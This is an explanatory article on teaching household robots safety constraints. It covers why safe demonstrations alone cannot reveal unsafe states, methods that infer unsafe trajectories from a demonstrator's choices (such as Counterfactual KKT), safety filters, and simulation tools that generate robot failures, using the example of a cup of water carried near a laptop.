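# Generating unsafe examples in simulation to teach household robots safety constraints

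## Why home demonstrations cannot show what is unsafe

Engineers teach household robots mostly by example. A person steers a robot arm through a chore, or does the chore in front of a camera, and a learning algorithm uses the recordings to train a policy, a program that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses. Almost everything in these recordings goes well because few people record themselves damaging things, so the robot gets no evidence about where, for example, a cup must not go. Researchers therefore generate unsafe examples, mostly in simulation, and use them to teach the robot safety constraints.

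The supply of good examples is growing. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) reports that people across India earn money by recording themselves doing domestic jobs. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes Memories.ai, a startup that has gig workers film physical work from their own point of view and whose customers include three frontier AI labs. Footage like this probably makes robots better at chores, but it does much less for safety, and collecting more of it does not fix the problem.

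### A cup and a laptop

*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a real robot arm carrying a full cup of water across a table where a laptop lies open. An ordinary collision check allows a path directly over the keyboard because the space above it is empty. A person would go around the laptop because the water may spill.

The *state* x is everything relevant at one moment, such as where the arm, cup and laptop are, how far the cup tilts and how full it is. The *action* u is the command the robot sends to its joints at that moment. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions recorded during one run of a task, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that a person or expert controller produces by doing the task acceptably. A *safety constraint* is a condition on states or actions that must hold throughout a run. When the constraint is written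 as a function c, it is satisfied by convention when c(x,u) ≤ 0. The *unsafe set* contains all the states and actions that violate the constraint, which are those with c(x,u) > 0.

For the laptop, Brunke and colleagues take the 3D points that the cameras recorded, copy them upward beyond the arm's reach, and fit smooth closed shapes around all the points. Let h(x) be positive when the robot's hand is outside this region, zero on its surface and negative inside. Then c(x) = −h(x), and the unsafe set is the column of air over the laptop. The column is unsafe only while the robot is carrying a cup with water in it. The same arm may carry a dry sponge through the column, so the state has to include what the gripper is holding.

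### Two wrong answers that fit perfectly

Suppose fifty people carry the cup and all of them go around the laptop. Every recorded state is labeled "safe". The unsafe set could be empty, in which case every state is safe and the fifty people just preferred the longer route. It could also contain every state that wasn't recorded, in which case the robot may never put its hand anywhere new. Both sets fit the labels, and so does any other set of unrecorded states.

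Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, counted the possible unsafe sets in a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Each square is either safe or unsafe, which gives 2²⁵ candidate sets, about 33.5 million. A demonstration shows that the squares it passes through are safe. After one demonstration 262,144 candidates remain, and after four there are 256. Since 256 is 2⁸, eight squares are still untouched, and each of them could be safe or unsafe independently of the others. A safe demonstration can never show that a square is unsafe, so no number of them can rule out the possibility that every square is safe. When Chou and colleagues added unsafe trajectories, inferred from more efficient routes that the demonstrator had not taken, the count fell from 256 to 3.

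The same problem arises outside toy grids. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out that if two constraints differ only on states the expert never visits, it is unclear how to choose between them. They call the problem ill-posed and note that earlier methods often ended up forbidding everything the expert had not done. They instead pool demonstrations from many tasks that share a constraint. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, and demonstrations of both tasks cover more of the safe states. The extra coverage rules out some over-cautious constraints, but to rule out the permissive constraint, Kim and colleagues also need to know the expert's reward.

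A learned classifier falls into the permissive answer very easily. Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, train a constraint function ĉ by minimising

L = Σ (1 − ĉ(x))² over contrast states + Σ (1 + ĉ(x))² over demonstrated states.

The contrast states come from simulated runs of a controller that stands in for the expert. The sum over these states pushes ĉ towards +1 ("unsafe"), while the right-hand sum, over the demonstrated states, pushes it towards −1 ("safe"). With only demonstrations, only the right-hand sum remains, and the constant function ĉ(x) = −1 makes that sum exactly zero. This classifier has no training error, yet it would label pouring water into the keyboard as safe. Testing it on held-out demonstrations would not reveal this error, because those are all safe too.

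Some methods create the missing labels from the demonstrations themselves, and Yang and Sibai describe three of them. Robey and colleagues build a region around the demonstrated states, sample points around its boundary and label them unsafe. Their follow-up work instead labels the outermost demonstrated states unsafe, without sampling. Castañeda and colleagues fit a model of the demonstrator's behaviour, choose actions that are unlikely under the model, simulate them and label the resulting states unsafe. All three methods treat unfamiliar states as unsafe. If no demonstrator happened to carry the cup past the fruit bowl, they would treat doing so as a hazard. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) is more careful. It treats demonstrated states as safe and states from another policy as unlabelled,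 a mixture of safe and unsafe states that the algorithm has to sort. This approach still requires runs from a source other than the demonstrations.

Unfamiliarity does help detect some failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) trains detectors on successful runs alone, and the best of them average about 76% balanced accuracy in simulation, where guessing would get 50%. But these detectors look for task failures, which are different from harm.

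### Failing and harming

A *task failure* means that the robot does not achieve the goal, whether or not anything comes to harm. A *safety violation* means that something comes to harm or the robot breaks a constraint, whether or not it achieves the goal. All four combinations occur with the cup:

| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal reached** | The cup arrives by a route around the laptop | The cup arrives, after splashing the keyboard on the way |
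| **Goal not reached** | The gripper closes beside the cup, which stays where it was | The cup slips out of the gripper and lands on the laptop |

A cup carried over the laptop without spilling also belongs on the right, because the robot broke the constraint and avoided a spill only by luck.

Robotics datasets and benchmarks mostly record whether the robot completed the task (the rows of this table) and ignore whether it acted safely (the columns). *Rollout then Recycle* (Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen, 2026) released 3,118 runs of seven learned policies on 12 tabletop tasks, along with the 600 demonstrations behind them, which it describes as "successful by construction". The policies failed in 73% of the runs, including all 270 attempts at clipping a cable. This is a lot of real failure data, but the operator graded each run only on whether the robot achieved the goal and how cleanly.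 A gripper that closes on air and a gripper that crushes the object both count as "failure", and a run that reaches the goal after knocking something over can count as a success. Training a safety constraint on the 2,288 failures would therefore mostly teach the robot to recognize incompetence, not danger. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) notes that household simulation benchmarks have typically had the same gap.

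A robot needs some skill to reach the lower left cell of the table. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) that a robot that cannot complete a task must still avoid harming people, animals and property, and that giving up halfway can leave it holding a load. A robot that abandons the cup task above the table still has to put the full cup down somewhere.

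### Why nobody simply collects the spills

The obvious alternative is to let robots fail in real kitchens and record the results. *COFFAIL* (Mitrevski and Salunke, 2026) comes close to this. It contains 79 successful and 48 anomalous episodes of a two-armed robot performing seven coffee-making skills, and the anomalies include missing objects, blocked cameras, collisions and failed attempts. For the pouring skill, the researchers replaced the liquid with small noodles "for safety reasons". The dataset therefore has ten failed pours but no spilled liquid, even though it was made to include kitchen mishaps. Their caution was reasonable, and anyone working in an occupied home would have to be even more careful.

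Harm is also rare because several things have to coincide. *FailureGen* (2026) notes that robot failures in general can depend on a specific combination of motion, object arrangement and contact. To wet the laptop, the robot needs a full cup, a laptop in the wrong place and a jolt at the wrong moment. When something does go wrong, dataset builders frequently discard the failed or near-failed trajectory or label it only coarsely, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). To help fill this gap, Robin Lab at the University of Texas at Austin is crowdsourcing a collection of manipulation failures called Oopsie Data, to which Selvaraj and colleagues have submitted their runs. However, the collection covers failures of all kinds, not only those that cause harm.

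Demonstrations can also contain unsafe behaviour. In a small user study by Brunke and colleagues, people who steered a robot arm to move a bottle violated constraints 5% of the time. These violations can serve as unsafe examples only if someone finds and labels them, which requires already knowing the constraint. Without labels, they enter the training set as good behaviour.

### What the robot does with a constraint

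Simply telling the robot in its prompt to be careful around the laptop can have little effect if it runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tried instructions of this kind on VLA policies in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*. If the training demonstrations contained no risky scenes, the policy may not have learned the safety constraint implicitly either. This is one reason to enforce constraints outside the policy.

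A *safety filter* is a layer that checks each action the robot proposes and replaces it if it would lead to a violation. In the version that Brunke and colleagues use, stripped of its extra terms, the filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_cmd‖² subject to ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here u_cmd is the proposed command, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the action u, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The hand may approach quickly when it is far from the laptop and h is large, but the permitted speed falls as h shrinks. At h = 0 the hand may slide along the boundary but not cross it. A command that already satisfies the inequality goes through unchanged. To make the arm more careful with a full cup, Brunke and colleagues replace α(h) = h² with h²/4, which cuts the permitted approach speed at any distance to a quarter.

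They compared three conditions in a scene with a laptop and books, where a person steered a robot arm holding a cup of water. Without a filter, the robot violated at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps. A filter with only geometric constraints, such as avoiding collisions, reduced this to 41.9%, and adding the constraints about water reduced it to zero. The score counts violations of the same constraints that the filter enforces, so the zero shows only that enforcement works once somebody has supplied the right constraint. Tsai and colleagues cite a similar result from 30 trials of CORE, a filter for a walking robot. The remaining failures came from misreading the scene or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

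Filters need examples of the states that make a spill unavoidable, as well as examples of the spill itself. A cup may still be outside the forbidden column but already moving too fast to stop before entering it. Control theorists use the term "backward reachable set" for the states from which no policy can avoid failure, and a filter has to intervene before the robot enters that set.

A motion planner uses the constraint before the arm moves. It looks for the trajectory with the lowest cost, for instance the shortest path, among those with c(x,u) ≤ 0 at every step. Chou and colleagues argue for a hard constraint here rather than a penalty added to the cost, because a planner can accept a penalty in exchange for a shorter path. If the detour around the laptop is long enough, a planner with a penalty will move the arm across the keyboard.

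Researchers write rules about the order of events in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The cup rule becomes "always: if the cup holds water, it is not above electronics". Tsai and colleagues give the example of a rule that a contaminated tool must not touch a clean surface until someone has sanitised the tool. A single snapshot cannot show whether this rule was followed. A program called a monitor can check a run against rules in this form and report when one is broken.

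### The simulators

A spill in simulation costs nothing, and a reset cleans it up. Whether the spill exists at all depends on the simulator. Most of the work on household hazards uses one of these four:

- **AI2-THOR**, from the Allen Institute for AI, offers furnished rooms in which objects have scripted states such as filled, open, hot or broken. A cup there is full or it isn't.
- **OmniGibson** is the simulator behind BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of household activities. It tracks the temperature of objects and represents liquids as particles, so water can actually land on the laptop.
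- **MuJoCo** is a physics engine for contact and motion, and **RoboCasa** builds kitchens on top of it. A robot can knock the cup into the laptop, but Balaji and colleagues could implement heat and liquid damage only in OmniGibson.
- **LIBERO** is a set of tabletop tasks with language instructions, popular for testing VLA policies. Its standard tasks score the goal alone, and Tabbara and colleagues had to modify them to get scenes in which a robot could do something unsafe.

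## Inferring unsafe trajectories from the demonstrator's choices

If a competent person who normally takes the shortest route carries a full cup the long way round a laptop, something must be wrong with the shorter routes. An algorithm can construct those routes and label them unsafe, although nobody took them. They are *counterfactual trajectories*, variations on a recorded run that show what would have happened if the person had acted differently. Chou and colleagues used this method to obtain the unsafe trajectories for their 5 × 5 grid.

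Unlike most recorded failures, a counterfactual of this kind reaches the goal more efficiently than the demonstration did, but breaks a constraint on the way. A constraint learned from such examples should therefore reflect clumsiness less, provided the demonstrator was avoiding harm.

### A detour of 40 centimetres

Suppose the person is trying to minimize only path length. The cup has to travel to a spot 1.0 m away, the laptop is in between, and the person takes a 1.4 m detour. The algorithm is given the start, the goal, the objective and how the arm can move. Any path from start to goal that the arm can follow and that is shorter than 1.4 m was open to the person and would have been better, so it must break a constraint that the algorithm has yet to learn. This applies to both the direct path and a 1.2 m path that clips the laptop's corner.

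If we divide the direct path into ten 10 cm cells, the first and last are safe because the demonstration starts and ends there. At least one of the eight cells between them is unsafe, so there are 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible sets of unsafe cells.

In a second demonstration, the person moves the cup between coasters in the third and seventh cells of the same line. The coasters are 0.4 m apart, but the person again takes a detour, travelling almost 1.2 m. Both coaster cells are safe because the cup stood there, and at least one of the three cells between them is unsafe. These three cells allow 7 combinations and the three other undecided cells allow 8, so 56 possibilities remain. More usefully, the algorithm has now traced a violation to one 30 cm stretch.

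The second demonstration helped because its start and goal were close to the hazard. Fifty more trips between the original two points would have added very little. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that picks the start and goal of each new demonstration to reduce the remaining uncertainty about the constraint. In a home, the robot would ask someone to move a cup between two points it has chosen, which is much easier than listing everything that could go wrong.

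### Searching for the cheaper routes

On a real arm, a trajectory consists of hundreds of numbers, so it is impossible to list every trajectory with a lower cost than the demonstration. Chou and colleagues sample them with a method called hit-and-run. It starts from one lower-cost trajectory, picks a random direction in the space of all trajectories, moves a random distance in that direction without leaving the lower-cost set, and repeats. After enough repetitions, the samples cover the set evenly. Sampling is fast when the robot's motion is linear and the cost is quadratic, and slower otherwise.

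The next step is to find an unsafe set that agrees with everything known so far. Divide the space into G cells and let O(z) be 1 if cell z is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The algorithm then looks for values of O that satisfy two conditions:

- For every demonstration, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is 0.
- For every cheaper trajectory, the sum of O(z) over the cells it visits is at least 1.

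This is an integer feasibility problem, which standard solvers handle. Many maps may satisfy the conditions, so Chou and colleagues find the cells that are certainly unsafe by assuming one cell at a time is safe and running the solver again. If no solution exists, that cell must be unsafe.

The 5 × 5 grid is small enough to enumerate the shorter routes instead of sampling them. The number of unsafe sets that remain possible falls as follows:

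| Demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trajectories only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| With inferred unsafe trajectories | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The last three candidates differ in only two squares. At least one of the two is unsafe, but no shorter route passes through just one of them, so under this cost function no further demonstration could show which candidate is correct.

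That leftover ambiguity is a mild case of a general weakness. Knowing that a trajectory is unsafe doesn't reveal which of its states made it so. If a trajectory visits T cells and its two ends are safe, the label rules out only one in 2^(T−2) of the candidate sets of unsafe cells. For the ten cells of the direct cup path, this is one in 256. Chou and colleagues learn more from each sample by changing only a short piece of the demonstration. If only one point changes and the new path does better on the demonstrator's objective, the new point must be unsafe, which halves the number of candidate sets.

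Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on what anyone can learn this way. If the robot moves at most Δx per time step, the method can prove states unsafe only if they lie within Δx of the unsafe set's boundary. A path to a deeper state has to pass through this outer shell first, and the violation might have happened there. For an arm that moves 2 cm per step, the method can prove only the outer 2 cm of the column over the laptop unsafe. A complete shell would be enough for a safety filter, because the arm can't jump over it, but the shell usually has gaps. When the cost is path length, the method cannot recover the parts along an obstacle's long straight edges, because no shorter path has just one state there.

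Sampling evenly from the lower-cost trajectories becomes very difficult for robots with many joints. Kim and colleagues avoid this by using reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error to maximize reward, which is cost with the sign reversed. They then treat anything the policy does that the expert doesn't as possibly unsafe. They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze whose walls it could walk through at a penalty. A constraint learned from one task contained imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning from all ten tasks together approximately recovered the real walls.

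### Sorting the states along a shortcut

Most of a shortcut is harmless. On the direct path, the cup travels about 70 cm over bare table and 30 cm over the laptop, so a classifier that learns to reject the whole path will also reject the safe states over the bare table. In *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, Peng and Billard (2024) use positive-unlabelled learning to separate safe states from unsafe ones. This method treats demonstrated states as safe and starts with no labels for the other states, which come from high-reward trajectories.

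Peng and Billard first train a classifier ζ(s) to estimate the probability that a state s came from a demonstration. They then assume that every safe state has the same chance f of being one of the demonstrated ones. This gives

ζ(s) = f × Pr(s is safe).

A state is more likely safe than not when ζ(s) > 0.5f, so the cut-off drops from 0.5 to 0.5f. Suppose f is 0.4. At a spot on the bare table near the start, which both the demonstrations and the shortcuts pass, ζ is about 0.4. The usual cut-off of 0.5 would label this spot unsafe, while the corrected cut-off of 0.2 labels it safe. Over the keyboard, where only shortcuts go, ζ is close to zero and both cut-offs correctly label the state unsafe.

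In each round, a policy searches for high-reward trajectories under the current constraint, a filter keeps only those that earn at least as much as the demonstration (by a set margin in some tests), and the classifier learns from them. Once the policy has learned to avoid the laptop, it stops producing data there, and the classifier can drift back to treating the area as safe. Peng and Billard call this constraint forgetting, and they fix it by storing the most clearly unsafe states from each round and reusing them.

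The assumption about f is hard to believe in a kitchen. If everybody passes the laptop on the left, the space on the right may be just as safe, yet it will almost never appear in a demonstration. The same researchers' follow-up, *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, calls the assumption potentially unrealistic and replaces it with a distance rule. A state on a high-reward trajectory counts as reliably unsafe only if it is far enough from the nearest demonstrated states. This brings back the idea that unfamiliar means unsafe, but only for states on a shortcut, so an unfamiliar corner of the table that offers no advantage isn't added to the unsafe examples.

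They tested the distance rule on a simulated arm that had to avoid tall cylinders. The learned constraint covered 94.2% of the unsafe region, but only 47.6% of what it marked as unsafe actually was, so the forbidden region was about twice as large as it should have been. The arm broke the true constraint in 0.47% of steps. Marking too much space as unsafe is probably the better error for a cup near a laptop, but an arm with many such constraints in a small kitchen might have very little room to move. In another test, a simulated arm learned to avoid a group of four cups and still avoided them when the start and goal changed. The demonstrations in these tests came from controllers, which are more consistent than people.

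### Counterfactual KKT

A policy searching for high-reward trajectories will break constraints along the way. This is harmless in a good simulator, but without one the robot would have to explore in the kitchen. *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation* (Quan, Xu and Liu, 2024) introduced ICSDICE, which works entirely from recorded data and looks for patterns of behaviour that earn more reward than the expert's. However, it needs a second dataset from policies that may violate the constraint, so in the cup example somebody would already have had to record the spills.

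Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove this requirement. Their method, Counterfactual KKT, makes up its own shortcuts from safe demonstrations alone:

1. **Learn the dynamics.** A neural network f̂ learns to predict the next state from the current state and action, using only the transitions in the demonstrations.
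2. **Add noise to the expert's actions.** The method takes a window of H = 24 consecutive steps from a demonstration and makes 64 noisy copies of the action sequence. Each copy starts from the same recorded state, and f̂ predicts where it leads.
3. **Score each copy.** The score is the reward collected during the window plus an estimate V̂ of the reward still to come: J = Σ γʰ r(x_h, u_h) + γᴴ V̂(x_H), where h runs from 0 to H − 1 and the discount γ = 0.99 makes later rewards count slightly less. V̂ is another network, trained on what the expert went on to earn from each state.
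4. **Compare it with the expert.** The method runs the expert's original actions through the same f̂ and scores them too. The difference between the two scores is the value-augmented advantage. If it is positive, the copy did better than the expert and becomes a negative example.

Without the V̂ term, only the reward inside the window would count. A noisy copy that rushed the cup towards the goal for 24 steps but ended up in a corner, from which it had to double back, would then look like an improvement.

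The noise is large. In the locomotion tests, its standard deviation was 2. The method clips all commands to between −1 and 1, so more than 60% of the perturbed commands end up at one of the limits. These copies start near the demonstration but are close to random motion after that. With 64 attempts per window, some still outperform the expert.

Zhang and colleagues prove by contradiction that a copy with a positive advantage must break the constraint at some step, provided that the expert is globally optimal, the dynamics model is exact, and V̂ is the true best reward obtainable by safe behaviour. Suppose that a copy has a positive advantage and all its steps are safe. If there is no safe way to continue from its last state, the true value there is minus infinity, so the advantage can't be positive. If there is a safe way to continue, the copy followed by the best safe continuation is a safe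 run that earns more than the expert's, which is impossible because the expert is optimal.

**The margin loss.** Let ĉ be the constraint network. For each selected copy, the method minimises

max(m − average of ĉ over the copy's steps, 0)².

This pushes the average above a positive margin m, which was 2 in the maze tests and 1 in the locomotion tests. The lemma guarantees only one unsafe step per copy, but the loss raises the average over all 24 steps. If the cup is over the laptop for six of those steps, raising ĉ over the bare table can reduce the loss just as well as raising it over the laptop.

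A second loss, computed on the demonstrations, has to correct for this. It is based on the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. Roughly, if the expert could gain reward by moving slightly to one side but doesn't, a constraint must be preventing that move, which it can do only when the expert is right at the constraint's boundary. The loss penalises ĉ for violating these conditions and for taking values above zero on demonstrated states. Zhang and colleagues check the conditions one step at a time because the exact version, which links all the steps of a trajectory, was numerically unstable.

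The method needs both losses. When Zhang and colleagues trained with the counterfactuals alone, the constraint rejected every transition in the test data on all five locomotion tasks. Training with the KKT loss alone made the constraint too permissive on four of the five. These two failures are close to the extreme answers that safe demonstrations alone cannot rule out.

### How well it works

The first comparison used four two-dimensional mazes and measured overlap, which is the area shared by the learned and true unsafe regions divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Counterfactual KKT averaged 0.707, ICSDICE 0.425, and SMODICE, an imitation method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for the purpose, 0.379. ICSDICE and SMODICE also had 7,000 extra transitions that could contain violations. For every method, the highest-scoring 15% of the maze counted as unsafe, so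 this test measures whether the learned constraint gives the right places the highest scores, not whether it sets the right threshold.

A planner that used the learned maps spent 4.2% to 9.3% of its time steps in the true unsafe region, depending on the maze, compared with 14.0% to 20.9% for ICSDICE. Some of these violations occur because the controller cuts corners in the maze. Even with the true map, it was in the unsafe region for up to 6% of steps. The learned maps are a clear improvement, but a robot arm that spends 5% of its steps over a keyboard is still not safe enough to carry water.

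The second comparison used five simulated locomotion tasks in MuJoCo, each with a hidden constraint such as a speed limit or a wall. Policies trained with the new constraint committed 34.6% to 96.8% fewer violations than policies trained with ICSDICE's constraint. The largest reduction was from 87.5 violating steps per 1,000 to 2.8, and the smallest was from 83.0 to 54.3. The new constraint came from safe data only, but the policies in this test also learned from the benchmark's 200,000 suboptimal transitions, so the full pipeline still used unsafe data.

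Violation counts can also be a misleading measure of a learned constraint's accuracy. Peng and Billard re-ran an earlier comparison in which one method had seemed to learn a better constraint than another. They found that both constraints overlapped the true one equally well and that the difference came from the settings used to train the policies. Zhang and colleagues report a more direct measure, the probability that the constraint ranks a random unsafe state above a random safe one, which would be 0.5 for guessing. It is 0.993 for the task with the wall, but only 0.602 and 0.616 for the two tasks that limit joint movement. On one of those two, violations still fell from 82.3 to 15.3 steps, so the constraint evidently helped the policy even though it distinguished unsafe states from safe ones only slightly better than guessing.

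Zhang and colleagues checked how often the selected counterfactuals were really unsafe by comparing them with the true constraints, which the method doesn't use during training. Depending on the task, 92.2% to 100% of the selected counterfactuals contained at least one violation, and 74.9% to 100% of the individual states in them were violations. So the labels are mostly right even though the lemma's assumptions don't hold exactly, but in the worst task about a quarter of the states labelled unsafe are safe.

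These percentages would probably be lower in a home, for two reasons. First, violations are very common in these benchmarks. Between 23% and 74% of states in the accompanying suboptimal data break the constraint, so even careless sampling would find many. Unsafe states would be rarer in a kitchen, where the space above a laptop, for example, is a small part of the room. Second, two of the five tasks reward the robot for speed but also impose a speed limit, so almost anything that earns more reward in those tasks is a violation. In household tasks, the goal rarely conflicts with the constraint so directly.

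### What people in kitchens are optimising

Only the test with the arm avoiding cups has taken place in a household scene so far. Three assumptions behind the tests look doubtful in such scenes.

**The reward is known.** All of these methods except ICSDICE, whose data include the rewards, start from a formula for what the demonstrator wants, usually path length, time or speed. Chou and colleagues have a good reason for doing this, because if the formula is unknown as well as the constraint, a detour could mean either that the direct path is forbidden or that the person likes the detour. In a home, nobody has the formula. Someone may carry the cup the long way, past the sink, to pick up a cloth they need next, and that path would be best even if there were no laptop to avoid.

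Zhang and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network trained to predict its values. On the task with the wall, violations rose from 54.3 to 133.5 steps per 1,000. They fell to 51.1 when the network also learned to match the formula's slope, since the KKT conditions depend on the slope. But this version still requires the true formula during training, so it doesn't show that the method works when the reward is unknown. Kim and colleagues describe an alternative by Lindner and colleagues that needs no reward. It treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and only lets the robot mix the demonstrated trajectories, which leaves it poorly prepared for a new chore.

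**The demonstrator is optimal, or nearly so.** Chou and colleagues allow for some inefficiency. If the demonstration may cost up to a fraction δ more than the best safe route, they treat as unsafe only the trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.2, the 1.4 m detour proves that paths shorter than 1.17 m are unsafe, including the direct path. With δ = 0.4, the limit is 1.0 m. No path is shorter than that, so the demonstration doesn't prove that any path is unsafe.

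They also tried a softer rule with people steering a car in a simulator. They treated a path as certainly unsafe if its cost was more than 10% lower than that of the person's path, and the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily to zero as its cost approached the person's. This experiment had the largest error of any they ran, which they had expected because some labels would be wrong.

A 10% allowance overestimates how efficiently people operate robots. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) studies competent people whose equipment makes their demonstrations slow. A joystick may control only some directions at a time, so the operator moves the arm sideways, switches mode, and moves it down. On a real arm, a policy that imitated such demonstrations took 100 seconds to complete a pick-and-place task, while a policy that was free to depart from them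 took 12. If the demonstrations were anywhere near as slow as the imitating policy, constraint inference with a 10% allowance would have labelled the 12-second motion unsafe.

Li and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evidence. They treat a route quicker than the demonstrated one as an improvement that the operator couldn't demonstrate. The recording doesn't show which interpretation is correct. Wrongly treating the quicker route as unsafe forbids a harmless shortcut, while wrongly treating it as an improvement could send the cup over the laptop. An operator may also take a slower route out of habit, which can look like avoiding danger. Pooling demonstrations from many people should help when their habits differ, but not when everyone in the household has the same one.

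The method assumes that **the hazard lies on a shortcut**. This assumption would worry a safety engineer most, because more data doesn't fix it. A demonstrator's choices reveal a constraint only if obeying it takes extra effort. Leaving a towel beside the hob saves a walk to the rail, so someone who always walks to the rail reveals a rule about towels and heat. Pouring water into a toaster saves nobody any effort, so no easier trajectory includes it. The algorithm therefore never generates that example and can't learn the rule against it, however many demonstrations people record.

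The inference also fails if the state omits what the hand is holding. Suppose one person carries water around the laptop and another carries a dry sponge straight over it. The first demonstration implies that at least one cell on the direct path is unsafe, but the second shows that all of them are safe, so the integer problem has no solution. A neural network would still return an answer somewhere between the two, with no indication that the problem was badly posed.

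### A version that takes instructions

*DEMONSTRATE* (Rickenbach, Lee and colleagues, 2025) brings this kind of inference closer to household work, using a robot arm that follows natural-language commands such as "grab the sponge and clean the plate with circular movements". A language model splits the command into small steps. A second model converts the description of each step into a list of numbers, which a neural network converts into weights for a cost function. A planner then finds the motion that minimizes this function while satisfying the constraints.

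The system infers constraints using the principle that Chou and colleagues introduced. It simulates random inputs and keeps the runs with a lower cost than a demonstration that had to avoid an unsafe region. It then looks for a simple shape, such as an ellipsoid, that every demonstration stays out of and every lower-cost run enters. The cost weights change with the instruction, but the constraint is the same for all tasks, so the arm would be no more careful around a laptop when told to carry water than when told to carry a sponge.

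In simulation, an arm using DEMONSTRATE succeeded in 94% of 50 attempts at wiping a pan, compared with 62% for NARRATE, an earlier system in which a language model writes the cost and constraints itself. Collisions caused 4% of the attempts to fail with either system. On the three block-building tasks, they caused fewer failures with DEMONSTRATE than with NARRATE, for instance 10% against 22% when building a pyramid. These counts exclude collisions that did not make the task fail. A controller produced the demonstrations in simulation, 20 for each of 90 small steps. Rickenbach and colleagues also ran the three block tasks on a real arm.

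To deal with the unknown reward, they collect two sets of demonstrations. In the first, the unsafe region doesn't affect the best route, and the system learns the cost from these demonstrations. In the second, it does, and the system uses the learned cost to work out which lower-cost trajectories the demonstrator avoided. Rickenbach and colleagues call this cumbersome. In a home, someone would have to carry the cup across the table once with the laptop put away and once with it open, and they would need to know already that the laptop was the hazard.

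## Perturbing successful runs and injecting faults

An algorithm that infers constraints from a person's choices has to know what the person wanted, and it finds only hazards that lie on a shortcut the person avoided. A physics simulator avoids both problems. An engineer can take a run in which the robot delivers a cup safely, make something go wrong partway through, and let the simulator compute what happens next. The cup then falls from wherever the robot was holding it, whether or not that place is on a shortcut.

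Engineers can edit the robot's motion, simulate a fault in the robot, or give the task to a partly trained policy. Each approach yields thousands of failures, but most programs that generate them check only whether the task failed.

### Editing the motion

*AHA* (Duan, Pumacay et al., 2024) introduced FailGen, whose approach later generators followed. FailGen works on RLBench, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks. RLBench stores each task as a short list of *keyframes*, the poses the robot's hand must pass through, such as around the cup and above the coaster. FailGen makes seven kinds of edit to these lists. The right-hand column below shows them applied to the cup.

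| Failure category | What FailGen changes | Likely result with a full cup |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete grasp | Leaves out the command to close the gripper | The hand moves on without the cup |
| Slip | Opens the gripper shortly after it has closed | The cup falls |
| Misaligned keyframe | Shifts a keyframe along one axis | The fingers hit the cup or miss it |
| Incorrect rotation | Turns the hand too far at a keyframe | The cup tilts and water runs out |
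| Missing rotation | Stops the hand from turning at a keyframe | The hand cannot level a tilted cup |
| Wrong action sequence | Changes the order of the keyframes | The hand goes to the coaster before fetching the cup |
| Wrong target object | Applies the motion to another object | The robot moves a dry mug and leaves the cup |

Duan and colleagues chose these categories by reviewing large collections of robot recordings and watching trained policies fail. FailGen tries every category at every keyframe, so a task with five keyframes gives 35 combinations. It keeps those that cause the run to fail RLBench's success check. Templates then turn each failed run into a question about a set of images, with an answer such as "The robot gripper rotated with an incorrect roll angle". This produced about 49,000 image-text pairs from 79 tasks.

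The pairs were used to train AHA, a vision-language model (VLM) that gives text answers to questions about images. On real footage of a robot arm attempting seven tasks, the larger version of AHA was right 64% of the time about whether a step had succeeded. GPT-4o, given five examples, was right 57% of the time. So the edits teach something about real failures. But three of the seven categories (incomplete grasp, wrong sequence and wrong object) usually leave the full cup standing where it was, and FailGen has no check to separate them from the spills.

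*Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from motions to plans. Its dataset has over 36,000 examples, half of them failures. In a *planning failure*, the robot's list of steps names the wrong object or the wrong place, puts steps in the wrong order, leaves one out, or includes two that contradict each other. For example, a faulty plan might tell the robot to put the cup on the laptop. A language model writes the first two kinds of error, and simple rules produce the rest. However, each planning example consists of an instruction, a plan and a picture of the scene before the robot moves. Nobody runs the faulty plan, so there is no physical outcome to label as harmful.

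*Execution failures* are steps that the robot carries out badly. In RLBench, Pacaud and colleagues create them by editing the motion, much as FailGen does. They also use real recordings from the BridgeDataV2 dataset, which can't be rerun with a different motion. For these, they either keep the images and change the instruction, or replace the final image with the first so that the robot appears to have achieved nothing. I-FailSense, another failure detector, relies on similar mismatches between instruction and behaviour. A model can learn from such examples to notice when a robot has not done what it was told, but the examples contain no accidents.

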